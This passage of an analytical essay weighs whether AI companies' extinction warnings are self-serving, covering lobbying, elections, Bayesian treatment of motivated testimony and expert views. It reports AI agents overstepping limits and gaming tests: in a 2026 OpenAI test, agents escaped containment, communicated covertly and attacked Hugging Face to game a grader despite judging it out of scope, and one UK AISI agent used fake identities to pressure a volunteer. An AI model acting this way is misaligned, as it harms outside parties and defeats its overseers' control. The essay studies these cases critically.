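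The bill's history counts against the idea that Anthropic designed it to burden small companies. A company with that aim would have wanted a low revenue threshold or none, so that the bill covered start-ups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. Amodei says Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

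In other concessions, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. If weak rules are a kind of capture, the pressure for them here came from the regulation's opponents, not from those who warned of catastrophe.

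Illinois restored the audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. An annual audit is the kind of fixed cost that would support the capture argument. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the main safety duties as duties of large frontier developers, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the Illinois, California and New York laws as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", perhaps simply because it finds one set of rules cheaper to follow than fifty.

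OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. The original version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A voluntary certificate can favour large companies even if it requires nothing of small ones, because a start-up that can't afford certification faces the same lawsuits without the defence. That would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they backed the bill for that reason.

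### Proposals that would help the leaders

Some of Anthropic's other proposals fit the charge better than the laws do. In July 2026 Amodei asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. He argued that distillation lets Chinese companies extract the abilities of American models and so get around export controls on chips (Quartz, 2026). The security argument may be sound, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to make it regardless, because distillation also lets these companies compete with Anthropic at far lower cost.

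He also called for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether or not the developer lets people download it, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Because the exemption depends on capability, a start-up that caught up with the leaders would lose it and would then spend a larger share of its revenue on testing than any of them.

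Sacks repeated his charge in August, after the investor Gavin Baker had criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker in a post, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the American offices that license drivers, calling it "a DMV for AI", and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026) accepts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that big companies find it easier to comply with rules, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. His comparison shows that a law can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading model, so it doesn't show how much room AI rules would leave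 for competition.

Warnings also give a company little control over what the government does in response. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) attributes the restriction to cybersecurity concerns, the kind of danger Anthropic had been publicising. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of backlash against its political positions, and said that its statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes.

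### Lobbying

In the third quarter of 2023, Anthropic, which had registered to lobby that year, spent at least $50,000 on lobbying, and Andreessen Horowitz spent $120,000. Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later the AI companies were spending much more, though each spent less than half of Meta's 2023 figure. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives their declared spending from July to September 2026 as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a record for each. The figures aren't strictly comparable because Nvidia used a different accounting method. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

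These totals are weak evidence about regulatory capture because, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, they don't show which side a company took on a bill or whether it got what it wanted. The subjects each company lobbied on are a little more informative. Anthropic lobbied on children's safety online, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also lobbied on export controls. OpenAI discussed safety oversight, but it also asked for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Competitors may need to share information about a dangerous flaw, but depending on how Congress writes the protection, it could also help them coordinate at their customers' expense.

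Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and once advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support. On her reading, they mostly want those two things, and they can lobby for both without warning of extinction.

### The 2026 elections

Election spending shows more clearly what each side wants, because AI money funded opposing campaigns. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. One of them, Leading the Future, supports candidates who want a single, light set of national rules. It raised $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.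 Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker*.

Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its political arm had raised $80 million, including $40 million from Anthropic, about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that other donors gave millions anonymously, so nobody outside the group can tell whether they would profit from regulation. Both AI companies stress that the committees are independent of them.

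| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterm elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected in November | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports these results. The two success rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In the two groups' most direct contest, a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had drafted New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million to support him, and he lost. OpenAI employees then objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million.

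Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, including $20 million for a committee in California. Nvidia has no political committee of its own.

Andreessen and Brockman have paid to defeat the people who write AI regulation, so the industry as a whole is probably not using fear to obtain it. The charge has to be limited to Anthropic and perhaps a few allies. Anthropic has spent a lot to get rules that would bind its competitors, but those rules would bind Anthropic too. Its spending could be an attempt to use fear to obtain regulation, or it could reflect a sincere fear of catastrophe, which would also lead a company to want rules for everyone.

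### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and external audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord places no burden on start-ups, so it can't have kept them out of the market. If it is a case of capture, it is the kind in which companies promise to regulate themselves and legislators then see less need for a law. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. In NBC's exit poll in November, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and the new members of Congress include people who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. But a federal law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it is far easier to block than to pass. If Congress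 does nothing, only state laws and their own promises will constrain the companies.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

*Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses a passage from June 2023 in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI systems used in hiring already reproduce prejudice, and people use AI to make fake pornography of real women. If the public and legislators can attend to only a few problems at once, talk of extinction may draw attention away from these harms, which would suit companies responsible for them.

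In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

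The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They affected concern about immediate harms less consistently.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
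| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The distraction hypothesis predicts negative numbers, but only one of the six is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at a 5% error rate would be expected to produce three or four significant results by chance even if every effect were zero, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and it goes against the hypothesis. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

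The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or false information, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate themselves as more worried about everything, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, saying that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it affects institutions through their agendas, funding and choice of experts.

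There is little direct evidence about how risk warnings affect institutions. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarming coverage often takes up existential themes, but that doesn't show that other stories lost space. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 AI guidelines, sorted them by whether they dealt with present problems, future ones or both. Researchers could sort each year's new AI laws the same way and see whether the share about present harms falls when extinction warnings increase.

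SB 53 shows how distraction could work in a legislature. The bill covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not cover a hiring system that rejects disabled applicants one at a time. If legislators spent their time on this bill and then felt they had dealt with AI, those applicants would be worse off.

Legislators don't seem to have forgotten present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and concluded that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. In 2026, when warnings of extinction were perhaps at their loudest, 43 US cities voted to restrict data centres. Valerie Foushee, one of the candidates Public First helped most, promised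 after her election to regulate chatbots as well as to demand transparency and technical standards. Nobody can say how much attention these problems would have received without the warnings, but these events are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres think both the warnings and the race to build powerful AI come from a worldview that wealthy people have paid to spread. In a 2024 paper they call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but many of their members hope that technology will transform humanity, or give great weight to the very long-term future.

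Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises four things the paper says the TESCREAL ideologies share. They descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and their memberships overlap. They expect either a paradise or an apocalypse. Discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, persist among them. They also have rich supporters, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Andreessen. Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence, and that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while avoiding responsibility for unsafe products.

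An idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Some early statisticians were eugenicists, but their methods still work. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are explaining why people pursue this goal, and that the prejudices survive. That would be a reason to watch for prejudice in AI companies, but not to reject an estimate of risk without examining it.

Their list of supporters also includes people on opposite sides of the political dispute. Andreessen has spent millions to defeat the kind of regulation that many effective altruists want. Torres has argued that the two sides' visions of the future are "more or less identical", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. The two sides may well agree about the distant future, but a shared ideology can't explain why they disagree about whether governments should restrain AI companies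 now.

The paper's engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, so such a system is inherently unsafe. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. People who fear extinction from AI could accept most of that argument, which is itself a warning about powerful AI.

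### Who pays the advisers

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes and steer it towards licensing rules that would favour leading companies. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, so he stood to gain if such rules helped it.

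Defenders of the fellowship reply that it doesn't tell fellows what to think, and that Congress has long used outside fellowships because it has too few technical staff. Neither point fully answers the critics. A foundation doesn't need to give instructions if it chooses people who already share its concerns, or pays for a programme that attracts them. But legislators can ignore a fellow's advice, and they also hear from company lobbyists.

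The reporting supports the claim that a few rich donors have helped put AI catastrophe on Washington's agenda. The claim that they did so to make money rests mostly on Moskovitz's investment. But he and Tuna had promised to give away most of their fortune years before Anthropic existed, so profit is an unlikely motive for the grants. The concern about influence remains, because even sincere donors can give their own priorities far more weight in Congress than other citizens can.

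## Whether motives or missing understanding make the risk unreal

An AI company can profit from a warning that is true, as makers of car seats do, but critics of AI companies sometimes argue as if a warning that brings in money must be false. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, a 2026 Indian Express column by a policy researcher at IIT Bombay, traces the warnings to the trillion dollars that investors have put into data centres and language models. That investment may explain why companies warn of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

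### What a motive does to a warning

Someone who hears a warning can use Bayes' rule to work out how far it should change her mind:

odds after = odds before × P(warning | risk is real) / P(warning | risk is not real).

The figures that follow are only illustrations. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company that profits from alarm would issue the warning with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.6 if it weren't. The odds become

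1/9 × 0.9/0.6 = 1/6,

or a probability of about 14%. A scientist with little to gain warns less readily, with probability 0.5 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it isn't. After his warning the odds become

1/9 × 0.5/0.1 = 5/9,

or a probability of about 36%. The company's warning counts for less because it would probably have come anyway.

If the company would give the same warning whether or not the risk is real, the fraction is 1 and she should stay at 10%. Her estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to warn when the risk isn't real, and a sales motive doesn't make that so. The motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it can't make it evidence of safety. She would learn more from the company's silence than from its warning. On the same figures, silence would bring her estimate below 3%, because a company so eager to warn would rarely keep quiet about a real danger.

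All this concerns testimony, where readers have to rely on the speaker, but they can check an argument for themselves, whoever makes it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which defends the warnings, discloses that its writer has a fiancé at Anthropic. That is a reason to discount the writer's overall judgement, but not the column's point that OpenAI's models attacked another company. Some critics of the industry accept that motives and facts are separate. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic flocks and the critical problem of useful AI* predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would produce more hype before selling shares, but also real advances.

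### Witnesses with less to gain

Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic, so his warning of extinction should count for less than an outsider's. Warnings from ten employees may count for little more than one, because colleagues read the same papers and talk to each other, and some joined the company because they were already worried. If the ten warnings were independent, and each as weak as the company's in the example, they would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the probability from 10% to 86%.

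The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is closer to the scientist in the example. The podcast Obsolete introduces him as someone as responsible as almost anybody for what AI can do today. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he had known the arguments about AI safety for some time but hadn't taken them seriously. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared, when he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. People usually need strong reasons to conclude that their life's work may be dangerous, so his warning carries more weight than a company's. Geoffrey Hinton's does too, because he gave up his job at Google to speak more freely.

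Neither man is completely disinterested. Bengio has chaired an international report on AI safety and promotes his own approach to safer AI, and their warnings have made both men more famous. They could also be sincere and wrong. Knowing how to build neural networks doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects, and Bengio admits that he and most of his colleagues expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. Other experts disagree with him, including his friend Yann LeCun, whose doubts should count as evidence if Bengio's warning does.

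People also have motives for dismissing the risk. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writes that those who want to speed up AI are often very rich people and technology companies who would profit from it. He compares them with fossil fuel companies, which gained by ignoring damage that would fall on other people. By the same calculation, if a company would dismiss the risk with probability 0.9 when it isn't real and 0.6 when it is, its reassurance should lower a 10% estimate only to about 7%.

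A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia led an open letter defending models whose weights anyone can download. Platformer quotes the letter's admission that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". Nvidia had good reason to leave that out, so it is better evidence than the letter's claim that open models help defend against attacks. Some AI companies have made sacrifices for the sake of caution, which adds a little weight to their warnings for the same reason.

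### Danger without malice

John Searle thought that computers could not rise up and kill people by themselves, because they have no minds. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy them. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, quotes Searle's claim that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". His argument is roughly this:

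1. The supposed danger is that a superintelligent computer will decide, out of malice, to destroy us.
2. Only something conscious can have a real motive.
3. Running a program doesn't make a computer conscious.
4. So the danger isn't real.

Even if the premises about consciousness are true, the premise about malice misdescribes Bostrom's worry. Bostrom had written that he made no assumption about whether a superintelligence would be conscious or have "true intentionality". Searle accepted that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. Hibbard replies in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) that the danger lies in how computers behave, as it does with self-driving cars.

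MIRI replies by imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard whose pieces can crush her, with the chess computer Deep Blue choosing the moves. She would care how good its moves were, not whether it was literally playing chess. In a real case from 2012, faulty software with no intent to harm anyone lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quotes, describes the danger as coming from good decisions in the service of a badly chosen goal. A system of the kind he has in mind picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

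EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, and U(o) is the value that the system's designers gave that outcome. If U leaves out something people care about, the system may sacrifice it completely. Suppose that a hospital program divides 100 nursing hours between x hours for new patients and y hours for checking on patients already in bed, and that its designers score it only on new patients. It will choose x = 100 and y = 0. The patients in bed go unchecked, although the program has nothing against them.

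Russell adds that a capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Neither behavior requires consciousness. Bengio similarly thinks that a system's abilities and goals matter, not whether its intelligence is "true".

A dangerous system also needs access to something it can damage. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up more control to an agent. Margaret Mitchell also co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, so at least one prominent skeptic of machine understanding doesn't infer that systems without it are safe.

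Capability does require understanding in one sense. A system can't choose well unless its estimates of P(o | a) are roughly right, and to outwit people who are trying to stop it, it would have to predict what they will do. On the compression account, such prediction is understanding. A sceptic can therefore argue that present models would fail at some step of a long plan because they mix sound procedures with heuristics. This argument is much better than Searle's, but it weakens as models improve because it depends on what they can do.

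### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

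Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

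The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out, but more than 90% of the agents then active on the shared message board took part. The investigators found no case in which ethical doubts significantly slowed the attack as a whole.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but the company supplied their data and could remove confidential details from their report. They had six days at its offices to study about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to why it acted.

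These doubts affect why we think the agents broke in more than whether they did. The agents had the skill to get in, kept trying new approaches when earlier ones failed, and found a route to the outside world that OpenAI had not meant to leave open. In 2024, Bengio described this kind of failure, in which a system that can't easily satisfy both its goal and a safety rule tends to look for a way around the rule.

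The evidence doesn't come only from AI companies. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no AI, disclosed to its own embarrassment that agents in its tests had targeted real people and organisations. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos model, invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused.

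### Agents, civilisations and the people responsible

Critics accept that the break-in happened but object to how people describe it. The Indian Express column argues that words such as "agents" and "messages" make the software sound human, which exaggerates its abilities and hides the real problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its models look unstoppable. She thinks basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) similarly criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation.

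Eryk Salvaggio writes in *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests) that OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards for the test, set tasks that no model had ever solved, leave an indirect route to the internet, and not watch what happened. He adds that "1,200 agents" mostly means one model running 1,200 times. Wijk and colleagues agree that about 95% of the agents came from a single research model.

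These critics are right about responsibility. However, we can test whether the word "agents" exaggerates by describing the events without it: copies of a program exchanged data, entered another company's servers without permission, and changed their approach whenever one failed. Hugging Face would find that description just as worrying. But "civilisation" suggests lasting institutions and shared purposes, which four or five days of messages can't establish.

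Salvaggio's point about copies implies that agreement among 700 of them is less impressive than agreement among 700 independent minds. But copies also share their faults, so a flaw that would affect one person in a large organisation may affect nearly every agent at once. Salvaggio himself thinks what these systems do is worth worrying about.

Platformer replies to the critics that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. If someone leaves a gate open and his dog bites a neighbour, he is to blame partly because he knew that dogs can bite without orders. Khlaaf's explanation and the warning about control are therefore compatible. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said of Anthropic's incidents that the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to. That wouldn't be true of OpenAI's agents, whose instructions allowed only one way of solving each task.

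### Dangerous because it does not understand

Some deflationists turn the inference round and argue that a system is dangerous because it doesn't understand:

1. People give a system important work because its answers look like those of someone who understands.
2. It reaches some of those answers by rules that fail in unusual cases.
3. It doesn't recognise these cases, so it gives a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.
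4. The more people let it do without checking, the more harm its errors cause.

The "stochastic parrots" paper belongs to this tradition. It warns, in a passage Willison quotes, that applications built to imitate people convincingly bring a "risk of extreme harms". The Indian Express column calls the technology unsuitable for medical advice, policing and the courts, where an arbitrary error can ruin a life. For the doctor treating the pregnant woman, a confident wrong diagnosis is a more immediate danger than a machine with plans of its own.

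The evidence about surface cues and mixed mechanisms supports this argument, and so does part of the Hugging Face case. The agents broke into a company because they mistakenly believed that a grader would read the records of their work on an exam and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they had worked out days before the attack.

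But better understanding wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack. The agents had recognised in writing that it was out of scope, and most went ahead. A system may cause harm because it misunderstands what people want, or because its training has made it pursue something else. Greater understanding removes only the first cause, and it could make a system that pursues something else more dangerous.

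### From a break-in to extinction

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning. But a break-in is very far from the end of humanity. The agents were working toward a better score, the attack faded after many of them stopped running at once, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

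To get from this incident to extinction, one has to add at least four claims. Future systems would have to be far more capable, and in many more areas than computing. They would have to pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and to keep doing so beyond a single test. They would need the means to kill on an enormous scale, and people would have to fail to stop them. The probability of this whole sequence is the product

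P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄,

where each p is the probability of one claim if those before it are true. If each is 50%, P is about 6%. If each is 90%, P is 66%, and if each is 10%, P is one in 10,000. The incident makes it more plausible that systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend, but says little about the other factors.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so Bengio suggests in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* averaging the product over the values that experts give. The result depends heavily on the most worried experts. If one expert puts every factor at 90% and another puts every factor at 10%, their products average 33%, whereas if both said 50%, the average would be 6%.

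Bengio also cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of extinction at 5%. He argues that this is far too high to dismiss as a remote possibility, worth discussing only because the stakes are enormous. He seems right, although he concedes that such figures are subjective and aren't enough to decide policy by themselves. The survey also predates the Hugging Face attack by nearly three years. The attack might reasonably raise a researcher's estimate, but how much it should do so depends partly on whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate.
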